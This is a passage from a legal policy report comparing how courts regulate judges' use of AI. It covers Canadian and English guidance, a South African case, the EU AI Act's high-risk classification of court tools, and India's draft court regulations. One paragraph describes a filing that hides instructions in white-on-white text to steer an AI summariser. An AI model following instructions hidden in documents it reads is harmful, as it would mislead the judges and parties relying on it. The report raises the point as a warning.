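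It is still hard to know what counts as displacing a judge's reasoning. Suppose the bail judge decides to release the young man because the summons went to an old address, and then asks an approved tool to turn her notes into three clear paragraphs. In that case, the reasoning is hers. Suppose instead that she has a feeling he should go home and asks the tool for the best grounds for release. The tool might produce the same three paragraphs, but she would be adopting reasons she had not thought of when she decided. A prohibition on displacing reasoning seems to cover the second request, though nobody reading the judgment could tell which request she had made.

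Canada's guidance is most emphatic that judges must not delegate their decisions to AI. Felsky and Eltis (2024) headed the preamble of *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, prepared for the Judicial Council, "No delegation of judicial decision-making". Two years later, Quebec's courts went into more detail, allowing generative AI for certain supporting tasks but not as a replacement for reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). Including deliberation is useful because a suggested answer can sway a judge most while she is still weighing the case.

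The texts differ most on disclosure. English judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and the guidance treats AI as another kind of preparation. This is partly comparable to a clerk's memo, which judges do not disclose either. But a losing party who does not know that AI summarised the file has no reason to ask whether the summary omitted the letter about the old address. CEPEJ gives the parties a right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted. This is broader than UNESCO's guidance on quotation marks because it can cover a summary or sentencing suggestion even if none of its wording appears in the judgment.

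### South Africa before its policy is final

Judges in South Africa have a principle to work with but no detailed rules. Their conference in July 2026 called for clear rules on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, with human oversight and judicial decision-making remaining central. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the policy was still a draft in October, after judges had raised concerns about governance and data security. Meanwhile, judges have worked out positions case by case. In *FJL v TGO*, for example, one judge distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker.

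*Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, is a good test of that distinction. The bank wanted to repossess a car because the buyer had fallen R98,204.30 behind. The buyer replied that the bank had failed to credit his manual payments. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile his payment records with the bank's ledger, found that the bank had credited the payments, and ordered the buyer to return the car. The judgment discloses the use of ChatGPT and adds that the judge had "interrogated" the reconciliation and was satisfied that it was accurate.

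The judge disclosed more than English guidance requires. Verification is harder to assess, because "interrogated" could mean tracing every payment to the ledger or reading the result and finding it plausible. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst whom Mawson interviewed, would accept such use if the judge checks the original records, including what the AI left out and what it assumed. Whether the tool merely assisted the judge depends on how its task is described. Matching payments to ledger entries is clerical work, but whether the bank had credited the payments was also a central factual dispute. CEPEJ allows preparatory help but forbids delegating the assessment of evidence, and this reconciliation could count as either.

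### Which instructions a judge can follow

An instruction is usable if a judge and a colleague who watched her work can agree on whether she complied. The English rule that judges "must always read the underlying documents" meets this test. In the burglary case, a judge who follows it will read the letter about the old address even if the AI summary omits it. The rule also helps against hidden text, which the English guidance and CEPEJ both warn about. A party can hide instructions in a document by writing them in white on a white background, where software can read them but a person cannot see them. A judge who has read the document may still notice that the summary does not match it.

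The rules on confidential information and approved tools are just as concrete. In England, an approved tool must keep its data in the UK, meet enterprise standards of data protection and have no web access. The English guidance explains how to use public chatbots safely, whereas the position statement allows only approved tools, so a judge who reads only the text addressed to her could misunderstand which tools she may use.

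Other provisions name an attitude or an aim. "Human-centered augmented intelligence", the central idea of the Philippine framework, would not by itself help a judge decide whether to open an AI draft before or after the hearing. Neither would an "appropriate level" of control or a dissenting attitude, and a judge cannot adopt such an attitude on demand forty times a day. In *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*, Escott, who has drafted similar guidelines, judged the Canadian text partly by its practicality, calling it a significant step but recommending changes. Statements of value are still useful because they give a court goals when it buys software or writes local rules.

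The most serious gap is the lack of an instruction for judges to form a provisional view before opening the AI's proposal. Such an instruction would be easy to write, but the English guidance, CEPEJ's guidelines and UNESCO's draft all omit it. CEPEJ's right to opt out comes closest, but a judge who opts out to avoid the tool's influence also loses its help.

The guidelines also don't address the time judges need for review, and a judge cannot make up for that omission herself. CEPEJ requires thorough review of every output, but expects generative AI to bring measurable improvements in response times and efficiency. Digital Watch reports that AI-assisted tools in Argentina increased case processing by nearly 300%. If the same number of judges worked the same hours, each case would get about a quarter of the time it had before. Some of the saving may have come from typing and filing that no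 judge needed to do. Before setting the next day's list of cases, a court leader would have to find out how much came from cutting the time judges spend reading and thinking.

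## How the EU's AI Act regulates tools that assist judges

Unlike the ethical guidelines, the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it places few duties on judges. It works like product safety law. The company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is the "provider", and an organisation that uses the system, such as a court, is the "deployer". If the system is high-risk, the provider must build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign suitable people to do so. These duties do not apply to most other court software.

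### Which court tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including education, border control and the administration of justice. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The most detailed interpretation is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

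The Commission reads point 8(a) as covering a tool only if its provider intends it to assist a judicial authority, or someone acting on that authority's behalf, with this kind of judicial work. Courts and tribunals are judicial authorities, but court administrators are not. A psychologist whom the court appoints to write a report may be acting on its behalf, but a party's lawyer or an expert hired by one side is not. Software that writes a lawyer's submissions therefore falls outside point 8(a), even if the judge later copies a paragraph from them into her ruling.

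The European Commission's draft guidelines depart from the Act's most literal meaning on one point. The Act joins two kinds of assistance, interpreting facts and law and applying the law to facts, with "and". The Commission treats them as alternatives, so helping with either is enough to make a tool high-risk, because either kind of help can matter greatly to an individual decision. "And" can have that meaning, as when a clinic that treats burns and fractures admits a patient who has only a burn. But a software company could reply that the same sentence uses "or" to bring in arbitration, so the legislators knew how to write an alternative. For example, a tool that explains what courts have meant by a "substantial risk" of absconding, but leaves the bail judge to apply that to the defendant, is high-risk on the Commission's reading and may not be on the company's. Only the EU's Court of Justice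 can settle the matter, since the guidelines are not binding.

The Act covers risk scores mainly through point 6 of Annex III, on law enforcement, which includes systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending. The European Commission counts criminal courts as law enforcement authorities as well as judicial ones. Some scores may still fall outside the Act, because it covers only "AI systems", which must infer from their input how to generate an output. In a footnote about apps that match voters with parties, the Commission gives "static questionnaires with fixed scoring" as an example of software that would not qualify. A European copy of the American Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up nine factors with fixed weights, would closely resemble such a questionnaire. If the analogy holds, the Act could exclude a score used to help decide whether someone is jailed, even though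 it covers software that interprets precedents for a contract dispute.

### Exemptions and hard cases

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an otherwise high-risk system if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or performs a preparatory task. The rationale is that such a system does not materially influence the outcome. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, although the Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly and national authorities can check the provider's assessment.

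Providers cannot claim an exemption for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or likely behaviour. A tool that scores people's risk of reoffending does this, so its provider cannot exempt it if it counts as an AI system.

The table shows how the draft sorts some common court tools. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page on its help desk for the Act, gives the same examples.

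| What the tool does | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments from the case file and the law | High-risk | It interprets the law and applies it |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders | High-risk | Its output is close to the decision |
| Suggests precedents and how they apply to the facts | High-risk | It influences the core judicial task |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) | It records without analysing |
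| Searches case law by keyword | Outside point 8(a) | It only retrieves |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) | It organises without evaluating |
| Sorts new claims by type of case | Exempt | Narrow or preparatory task |
| Improves the style of a judge's finished text | Exempt | The human activity is complete |
| Checks a judge's draft for facts it does not address | Exempt | The human activity is complete |

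Tools that help judges with small claims are high-risk even though little money is at stake. This is compatible with CEPEJ's recommendation of payment orders as a good area for courts to pilot generative AI, because a high-risk system is lawful as long as the provider and the court meet their duties. A sorting tool loses its exemption if it also recommends whether a case is admissible based on more than technical checks, even if court staff review the recommendation afterwards. A European version of Brazil's VICTOR, which helps identify appeals that meet a legal threshold, would probably be high-risk for this reason.

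Legal research tools are harder to classify because the draft supports three different answers. Keyword search falls outside point 8(a). An advanced search engine that takes questions in ordinary language and summarises the decisions it finds falls within point 8(a) but is exempt, because the European Commission considers its task narrow and procedural. But the Commission also writes that a system is likely to be high-risk if it identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text, or infers legal reasoning from several sources. Current legal research products can do all of this in one answer. A provider would have to guess which example its product resembles most, and has an incentive to choose the search engine because it is exempt.

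The draft's treatment of chronologies is also questionable, because software that builds one has to select which events to include, which is partly a judgement about relevance. Leaving out the letter about the burglary suspect's old address can mislead the judge as badly as a poor summary. The draft acknowledges a similar problem with transcripts, where errors may affect fundamental rights. In the Commission's view, such errors do not make transcription software high-risk, because the classification depends on the tool's purpose rather than the damage a mistake could do.

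Another exemption covers tools that check a finished draft. Suppose the bail judge has written an order to detain the young man, and a tool compares it with the file and flags that the order never mentions the letter. The tool is exempt as long as it does not assess whether the letter is credible or suggest what the judge should make of it. This gives software companies a reason to build tools that judges use after forming their own view, which the main ethical guidelines do not require. The exemption is open to challenge, however, because the draft guidance also requires that an "improvement" by the system leave people's rights and legal position unchanged, and a judge who rereads the letter may decide to release the man. The best answer is probably that the judge made that change and the software only flagged an omission.

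### Why a human reviewer does not exempt a tool

According to the European Commission, a judge's review of every draft does not keep judgment-drafting software out of the AI Act's high-risk class. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which human review does not change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company cannot avoid the classification by promising oversight.

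If review by a judge were enough to exempt a tool, point 8(a) would cover almost nothing, because it concerns tools that assist judges and nearly all of them have a judge at the end of the process. Human involvement matters only as evidence of what the tool does. If a judge has already finished her draft, that helps to show that the software is checking her work, but her reading the software's draft later does not.

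The Commission's draft also treats linked modules as one system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. Otherwise, a provider could split a drafting system into separate programs that extract facts, find precedents and assemble text, and then claim an exemption for most of them as preparatory. The rule also covers AI agents that carry out a series of linked actions. A module can keep its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not feed into the part that influences the case.

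### What providers and courts must do

Article 14 requires providers to design their systems for human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, and remain aware of automation bias. *Human Oversight*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools, also lists the ability to disregard an output and to stop the system in its summary of the article. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

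The Act leaves the design to the provider. A good drafting tool might link each statement of fact to the page of the file it came from, so that the judge can check it in seconds. If a poor tool showed a warning about automation bias every morning, the judge would soon dismiss it without reading, but the provider could still argue that it had enabled her to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about whether awareness is enough apply especially to judges, who may know about the bias but have little time to check the tool's output on a day with forty hearings.

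The court's main duty as a deployer is in Article 26(2). Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it as a duty to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. Article 26(2) also requires the court to give them the "necessary support". It does not mention time, but a court that gives a judge five minutes to review a draft and its file would struggle to show that it had supported her.

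The duty to assign human oversight is hard to apply in courts. The judge is the natural overseer because nobody else has the authority to reach a different result. A court can train her, but it cannot supervise how she decides without threatening her independence. It would probably also need a technical officer, who could not change a ruling but might understand the software better and notice if it started generating fake citations.

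Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they start using it. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, which should include courts, and on some other deployers. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to fill in a standard questionnaire and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The draft questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

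### One tool from classification to use

Suppose 3,000 passengers sue an airline over delayed flights, and the court wants to buy a type of tool that the Commission describes. The tool extracts the facts from each claim and groups similar claims. It searches earlier decisions for similar cases and the reasoning courts used in them. It then suggests a result for each claim and supplies matching paragraphs for the judgment.

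The provider starts with the tool's intended purpose. Its manual and sales material describe a product for judges, so the tool is meant for a judicial authority. Finding patterns of reasoning in earlier decisions helps with interpreting the law, and proposing paragraphs for a particular passenger's judgment helps with applying it. The tool therefore falls under point 8(a) whether the "and" between interpreting and applying the law requires both functions or only one.

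The provider then looks for an exemption. Grouping the claims would be a preparatory task if the tool did nothing else, but proposing text is not preparatory, because the text recommends a result in a specific case. The tool does not improve a finished human activity either, since the judge has not yet decided anything. Nor does it merely detect patterns in past decisions, because it uses those patterns to propose new decisions. It probably does no profiling, since it evaluates delays rather than passengers, but an exemption also requires one of the four conditions.

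The Commission would refuse to let the provider exempt the grouping module and accept the duties only for the rest of the tool, because a sorting mistake can lead to a wrong draft ruling. In one passenger's claim, a storm delayed her flight by an hour, and a missing crew then delayed it by another six. The grouping module files the claim under "storm". The drafting module then proposes to dismiss it, because EU law excuses airlines from paying compensation for delays caused by extraordinary events such as severe weather. If the grouping module were used alone, the mistake would only have put her file in the wrong pile.

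The tool is high-risk even though the judge will sign every judgment, so Article 14 applies to its design. To make oversight possible, the provider could show the judge which facts put a claim in the "storm" group and let her move it to another. The court must choose and train the judges who will use the tool, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start. It must also decide how much time the judges get for review, because the Act sets no minimum. At two minutes a claim, reviewing all 3,000 would take 100 hours, and the judge would have to find the missing crew within those two minutes.

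### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the National Law Review reports that it took effect three days later, less than a week before the original date.

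One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, which covers providers' quality management. A company building software for judges therefore has no harmonised standard that defines adequate human oversight.

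Tools that courts already use may have longer to comply. According to the European Commission, the Act generally applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The draft still gives August 2026 as the cut-off between old and new systems, in line with the original timetable.

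The European Commission's website still presents the guidelines as a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) gives 23 June as the end of the consultation. They cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do, which matters more for judges.

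### What a compliant court could still get wrong

A court in 2028 could do everything the Act asks, using a drafting tool that links its statements to the case file and giving the judge two days of training and enough time. If the judge still approved forty drafts in one afternoon without reading them, the provider would have broken no duty, and it seems the court would not have either. It would also be hard to find an article of the Act that the judge had broken.

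Recital 61 is the passage in the AI Act that best describes the failure of a judge who signs a decision without considering the case. It states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals form part of the introduction to an EU law. They explain why legislators adopted the articles and help courts interpret them, but they do not themselves create obligations. The Commission uses Recital 61 to explain why judicial tools are high-risk and purely administrative ones are not. No article of the Act requires a judge to consider the case before signing.

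The judge's duty to decide has to come from outside the AI Act. A judge who leaves the decision to a tool may violate national procedural law or the right to a fair trial, and possibly GDPR Article 22 if her involvement is only a token gesture. The Act presupposes these duties and is meant to make them easier to fulfil. This is a real contribution, because ethical guidelines cannot force a software company to redesign its product. But the Act mostly improves the conditions for oversight, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) requires a court to measure how many of a tool's mistakes its judges catch.

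Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist in decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by such a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. If courts apply these provisions fully, a losing party in the EU will learn more about the use of AI than one in England, where judges generally need not disclose it. The party could then ask whether the judge had read the file. The authorities that enforce the Act would have difficulty asking this, because Article 74(8) bars them from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity, much as the GDPR does.

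### When a judge uses a general chatbot

The discussion so far covers products made for courts, but a judge can also paste a case file into ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design specifically for judges. Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

In a non-binding draft, the European Commission interprets the intended purpose of general-purpose AI systems broadly. If a provider's materials present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, especially when they are foreseeable. Forbidding judicial use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing promotes it. By this reasoning, many general chatbots would be high-risk, and their makers would have to give judges the design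 features that Article 14 requires. The chatbots would also be high-risk for hiring and for marking exams. This reading is sweeping, and the final version may well be narrower.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) takes the view that the user of a general-purpose tool determines its intended purpose, and that a user who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. This is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what the provider intends, but it has some support in Article 25, under which a deployer can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A court that sets up a chatbot with standing instructions for drafting bail rulings and gives it to all its judges seems a clear example. It is doubtful that one judge changes a system's purpose by typing one question. The European Commission writes that the circumstances in which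 a judicial authority uses a system do not determine its risk class, and it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Suppose that in 2028 a German judge did what the South African judge did in *Absa Bank v Masina* and asked ChatGPT to reconcile a buyer's payment records with the bank's ledger. ChatGPT would be helping the judge interpret the facts. If OpenAI's materials did not exclude this use, then under the Commission's approach OpenAI would be responsible for the design and the court for assigning and training the judge. If OpenAI had clearly and consistently excluded it, the judge would be using ChatGPT outside its intended purpose. The Act's oversight duties might then apply to nobody or, on DLA Piper's view, the court might become the provider of a model it did not build and cannot inspect. To avoid both results, a court has to tell its judges in advance which tools they may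 use and for what.

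## Court rules that ban, restrict or pre-approve AI uses

A court system can also control AI by banning some uses and requiring approval for the rest. The Supreme Court of India (2026) proposes both in its draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts. The draft would bar Indian courts from using AI to score a defendant's risk and would require judge-led bodies to approve almost every other AI system before a court used it. It is much clearer about which tools judges may not use than about how far they may rely on the others.

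### From local policies to a national draft

In December 2025, India's law minister told Parliament that courts were using AI only in pilot projects and had no formal policy on it, according to The Tribune's *AI use in courts at pilot stage, no formal policy yet*. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* contrasts the approaches of two of the High Courts, which head the judiciary in India's states. Kerala's High Court issued an AI policy and required its district courts to transcribe witness testimony with a tool called Adalat AI. Gujarat's policy emphasises the danger of relying on AI too much.

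A committee of three Supreme Court judges, headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha, published the national draft on 3 June 2026. It gave the public until 20 June to comment, then extended the deadline to 15 July. The draft covers both judging and administrative work in every court in the country, and in tribunals and commissions that decide cases.

India's draft regulations define an AI system broadly enough to include a general chatbot used for a court's work. Under these rules, the South African judge who asked ChatGPT to reconcile payments in *Absa Bank v Masina* would have needed written approval for the tool, and probably separate authorisation to send the parties' financial records to an outside server. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R object, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, written for the Alternative Law Forum, that the draft has no mechanism for monitoring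 AI that judges and lawyers use outside the approved list. A court will struggle to enforce a ban on unapproved chatbots when judges can use them on their phones.

### Banned, permitted and conditional uses

Regulation 4 sets out the principle of human primacy. AI must remain "strictly subservient" to human judgment, and only judicial officers may make final decisions on matters of law, fact and justice. Regulation 19 lists permitted uses of AI, and regulation 20 lists prohibited ones.

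| Use of AI | Status in the draft | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility or credibility | Banned | None would make it lawful |
| Predicting the outcome of a dispute | Barred by regulation 16 | None would make it lawful |
| Advising on adjudication or sentencing | Needs approval | Independent evaluation by the judge |
| Legal research and summaries | Allowed with approval | Reasonable care to verify |
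| Transcribing hearings | Allowed with approval | An officer reviews and certifies the transcript |
| Translating judgments and filings | Allowed with approval | A person verifies the translation |
| Scheduling hearings and finding defects in filings | Allowed with approval | The court can certify the tool instead of checking each output |

Regulation 20 describes its prohibitions as absolute, and no court authority may relax them. A few have built-in exceptions, however. For example, courts may not train AI on personal data unless the responsible committee approves. Under Regulation 54, other laws prevail over the regulations if they conflict, so Parliament could presumably allow risk scores by statute.

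### The ban on risk scores

Regulation 20 forbids risk scoring "for any purpose" in court. A separate clause forbids using AI to predict or infer how a party, an accused person, a witness or a lawyer will behave. In the burglary case, the judge would therefore decide on bail without seeing a "high risk" label. She would still have to predict whether the young man would return for trial, using the file and the hearing.

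As a safeguard against rubber-stamping, a ban is easier to verify than a duty to review, because an observer can check whether the judge received a score without having to work out what she was thinking. A ban also prevents anchoring, which careful checking may not. France's older ban is weaker in this respect, since it stops a court from basing certain decisions on a profile but does not stop the judge from seeing one. Under India's approach, judges lose whatever a score would have added to their own predictions, and the size of that loss depends on how they perform with and without scores.

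The ban may also not cover the kind of tool that courts use most. It applies only to scores from an AI system, which the draft defines as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" decisions, predictions and recommendations. The American Public Safety Assessment has fixed weights and does not learn while in use. The same definition lists "algorithms" as an example of AI, so an Indian court might decide that such a scorecard counts. If the court decided otherwise, the ban would prohibit a machine-learning model but allow a cruder tool that produces the same label, even though a judge can defer to either.

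The prosecution could also give the judge a score. Regulation 20 lets parties submit AI output as evidence if they fully disclose what it is. Suppose police software rates the young man high risk and the prosecutor attaches the rating to the file. The ban on scoring should prevail, because it covers all court processes, including the handling of evidence. But the prosecutor could argue that the police produced the score before the case reached any court. The committee could settle this by forbidding judges to receive such scores from anyone.

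### How far AI may inform a decision

Regulation 20 of the draft bars any judicial outcome that comes from "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone" or rests solely on AI-generated material. This resembles the GDPR's test of a decision based "solely" on automated processing. But the draft defines algorithmic decision-making as using an algorithm's output, "in whole or in part", to inform, recommend or arrive at a decision. By that definition, a judge who reads an AI summary before ruling engages in algorithmic decision-making, even if she also reads the whole file.

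The word "alone" could then be read in two ways. On the first reading, a process counts as algorithmic decision-making whenever an AI output informs the decision, so the ban covers every ruling a judge makes with AI's help. The committee cannot have intended this, because regulation 19 permits AI research and summaries. On the second reading, any human contribution means that the algorithm did not act alone, so a judge who skims an AI summary and signs the ruling has complied. Limiting the definition to outputs that determine a decision would fix the first problem but not the second.

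A neighbouring clause sets a higher standard by requiring "independent judicial evaluation" of any AI output on a question of adjudication or sentencing, with a human in the loop. The draft defines human-in-the-loop as mandatory review, supervision and verification by a person, so an unused opportunity to object is not enough. A judge who signed an AI draft unread would break this rule. The clause is still awkwardly drafted. It forbids AI to "perform the function of adjudication or sentencing" without a human in the loop, which implies that AI may perform that function with one, although regulation 4 reserves it for judges.

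Regulation 16's ban on using AI to predict the outcome of disputes is also hard to apply to advisory tools. A tool that analyses 500 past burglary sentences and suggests 36 months advises the judge, but it also estimates what a court would do. If the committee approves the tool as merely advisory, anchoring is again a problem, because the suggested figure can influence the sentence even when the judge evaluates it independently and rejects it.

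### Explainable tools and black boxes

Regulation 7 requires AI systems to be explainable but also allows opaque ones under "heightened scrutiny", with restrictions in high-risk uses. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, a body of lawyers who practise before the Court, considers this a contradiction. According to LiveLaw, it argues that people cannot meaningfully trace how a modern generative model produces its output. It wants the regulations to prohibit such "black box" systems in high-risk uses.

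Regulation 20 of the draft bans opaque or unexplainable systems from any court process that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty. Read strictly, this arguably rules out using a language model to summarise the burglary file for the bail hearing. Yet regulation 19 permits AI summaries, and it would make little sense to allow them only when a party's rights or liberty are not materially affected.

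The definitions offer a way around the ban. The draft treats a system as explainable if it can, on request, give an account of its reasoning that someone without technical knowledge can understand. Any good language model can write such an account, whether or not it is true. The same model probably also meets the draft's definition of a black box, because nobody can explain its internal workings in terms of identifiable rules or factors. In a dispute, the supplier would rely on the first definition and the losing party on the second. For a summary, a better test would be whether the judge can trace each statement to a page of the file, which she can check without knowing how the model works.

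### When officers may skip the check

Regulation 8 requires reasonable care to verify AI output before anyone uses it, but the officer responsible for the tool may waive verification if she records her reasons in writing. The draft doesn't limit those reasons, so "heavy workload" might be enough on a day with forty bail hearings. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the regulations to specify limited grounds for waiving verification.

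The waiver probably does not extend to sentencing or other adjudication, because regulation 20 requires a human in the loop there, which includes verification, and nobody may relax regulation 20. The final text should make this explicit, since a judge who reads only regulation 8 could reasonably conclude that she may skip the check. Written waivers at least let an appeal court see which outputs nobody verified, while there is no record when a judge simply fails to check.

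Administrative tools get a broader exception. The AI Secretariat, a support office attached to each court's AI committee, can certify such a tool as reliable, after which staff no longer have to verify its individual outputs. This is sensible for a program that fills in names on a summons, but riskier for software that schedules hearings, which the draft also classes as administrative. If the software places the young man's bail application three weeks down the list, he spends three weeks in jail before any judge considers whether he should be there. The Advocates-on-Record Association makes the same general point about urgent listings and filing defects, and recommends restricting AI in administrative work that materially affects the outcome of cases. The draft would be safer if it classified tools by their effect on people instead of by the department that uses them.

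### The presumption in favour of adoption

Regulation 16 directs every court to seek out AI tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delays or make administration more efficient. The presumption is in favour of responsible adoption unless someone proves otherwise. Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", favours adoption whenever other things are equal.

Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R call the presumption arbitrary because India has no comprehensive evidence that AI improves judicial outcomes without compromising constitutional values. They would require a tool's supporters to show first that it is necessary. Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* reports that the Advocates-on-Record Association also wants a more precautionary approach, with AI kept away from functions that directly affect litigants' rights until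 safeguards exist. The Chartered Accountants Association in Surat, however, strongly endorsed the innovation-friendly approach, according to TaxGuru, a tax and business law website.

The presumption is narrower than its critics suggest, because the word "demonstrably" requires someone to show a benefit. Delay is also an injustice to a person in jail awaiting trial. But a tool can reduce delays by leaving judges less time to read, and this would appear as a success in the court's statistics. The paperwork requirements also favour adoption. A committee that refuses a tool must give written reasons and restrict the tool no more than necessary, while regulation 19 requires only written approval, without reasons, for a use on the regulation's list.

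Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R read regulation 16 as obliging officers to use AI unless they record reasons for refusing, which seems to overstate the duty. Reasons are required for a "restriction on, or refusal to permit" the use of AI, and a judge who chooses not to use a tool has not restricted anyone else's use of it. A judge who forbids her staff to use AI, as about a fifth of the surveyed American federal judges do, might have to give reasons. Regulation 40 lets the officer supervising a system accept, modify or reject any output. Unlike the Council of Europe's guidelines, it does not give judges an express right to opt out of receiving suggestions.

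### Approval, registers and audits

AI systems would need approval from a permanent Apex Body at the Supreme Court or from the AI committee of the relevant High Court. Each committee would include at least three judges and meet at least every three months. Before approving a system, the body must obtain an assessment of the system's training data, security, risk of bias and hallucination, and arrangements for human review. It may also order a test in an isolated environment, but no court may use the test's outputs in a real case.

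Once the committee approves a system, the court enters it in a register, along with its supplier, its permitted purposes and any incidents. The system must undergo an audit at least once a year, and any use beyond the approved purpose needs new approval. The Secretariat can fast-track approval of an administrative tool within thirty days if the tool resembles one already approved, involves no personal data of the parties and does not affect adjudication.

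Judges would run this system, so it avoids a weakness of the EU's rules, whose enforcers may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. An Indian AI committee could suspend a tool without raising fears of government interference with judges. But the Apex Body would have to promote AI as well as regulate it, and two of its committees would develop tools that it might then approve. The audits would also be in-house, and courts could not give outsiders the source code to audit elsewhere. The Surat accountants suggested independent but confidential audits, which seems a reasonable compromise.

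The draft examines tools much more closely than it examines the people who review their output. Its criteria for trials include accuracy, reliability and fairness, but not the share of errors that judges catch. An isolated trial would be a good place to measure this, because the Secretariat could plant mistakes in draft rulings without putting a real case at risk.

The incident database has a similar limitation because it includes only the problems that the officer supervising a tool notices. She must immediately report any error, malfunction or bias that could have legal consequences. A court could record very few incidents because its tool is excellent or because its judges approve every draft without reading it.

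### Accountability, disclosure and remedies

Regulation 8 makes an officer who uses AI to make a decision solely accountable for it. She cannot excuse a plainly wrong ruling by blaming a hallucination or an opaque system. According to LiveLaw, the Advocates-on-Record Association calls this a "black box paradox" because the draft does not explain how to enforce this accountability when the AI's reasoning is incomprehensible. The objection has little force for a false citation, which the officer can look up, but more for a recommendation whose basis she cannot check.

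The draft regulations also weaken accountability by leaving the consequences of a violation vague. After a prohibited use, the AI committee may order whatever "remedial measures" it thinks appropriate, including suspending the system. The regulations do not specify a penalty for the judge or settle whether her ruling stands. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R argue that this gives the authorities too much discretion and makes the law unpredictable.

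A party harmed by a prohibited use of AI may apply for a remedy to the court that used the system. This grievance mechanism does not cover harm from a permitted use, such as an AI summary that leaves out a letter about a burglary suspect's old address. High Courts may set up procedures for other complaints about AI, and existing legal remedies remain available, but accountants in Surat wanted the mechanism itself to be broader.

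The suspect would at least be more likely to learn about the summary in India than in England, where judges generally need not disclose their use of AI. Regulation 43 requires Indian courts to inform the parties when AI materially assists with tasks such as document analysis. Lawyers must declare any use of AI in preparing a document, whether or not it was material.

The Advocates-on-Record Association wants to delete the lawyers' duty to declare AI use. According to Bar and Bench, the association argues that advocates already answer personally for their filings and that a declaration could prejudice their clients or influence the judge. It proposes that advocates instead certify that they have personally verified every citation and authority. This would probably protect judges better, because once most lawyers use AI, a declaration of its use gives a judge almost no indication of whether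 a cited case exists.

### Whether the regulations would bind the High Courts

The Association also questions the Supreme Court's power to make these rules. Article 145 of India's Constitution lets the Court regulate its own practice and procedure, but the High Courts have separate rule-making powers, and the draft does not identify its legal basis. The draft partly avoids this problem by letting the chief justice of each High Court choose when the regulations take effect there. There is no deadline, so Kerala could adopt them at once while Gujarat waited for years. The Association's objection would still apply in any High Court that adopted them, because the Apex Body's minimum standards would be mandatory there.

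If adopted, the Indian draft would affect even routine tools. Kerala's courts could continue to transcribe testimony with AI, but a designated officer would have to review each transcript and certify its accuracy. The draft also classes the recording of evidence as part of adjudication, so new transcription software could not use the fast track for administrative tools. The European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, leave transcription outside the judicial high-risk category. The Indian draft allows a year after commencement for a compliance review of systems that courts already use. The Advocates-on-Record Association wants systems audited before the new framework starts, including SUVAS, which translates judgments, and SUPACE, which is still experimental.

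When the Association presented its comments in July, Justice Narasimha promised extensive deliberation in the following weeks. The regulations were still a draft on 24 November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that many Indian judges were already using AI for research and to dictate their orders.

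## How courts respond when a decision-maker has delegated to AI

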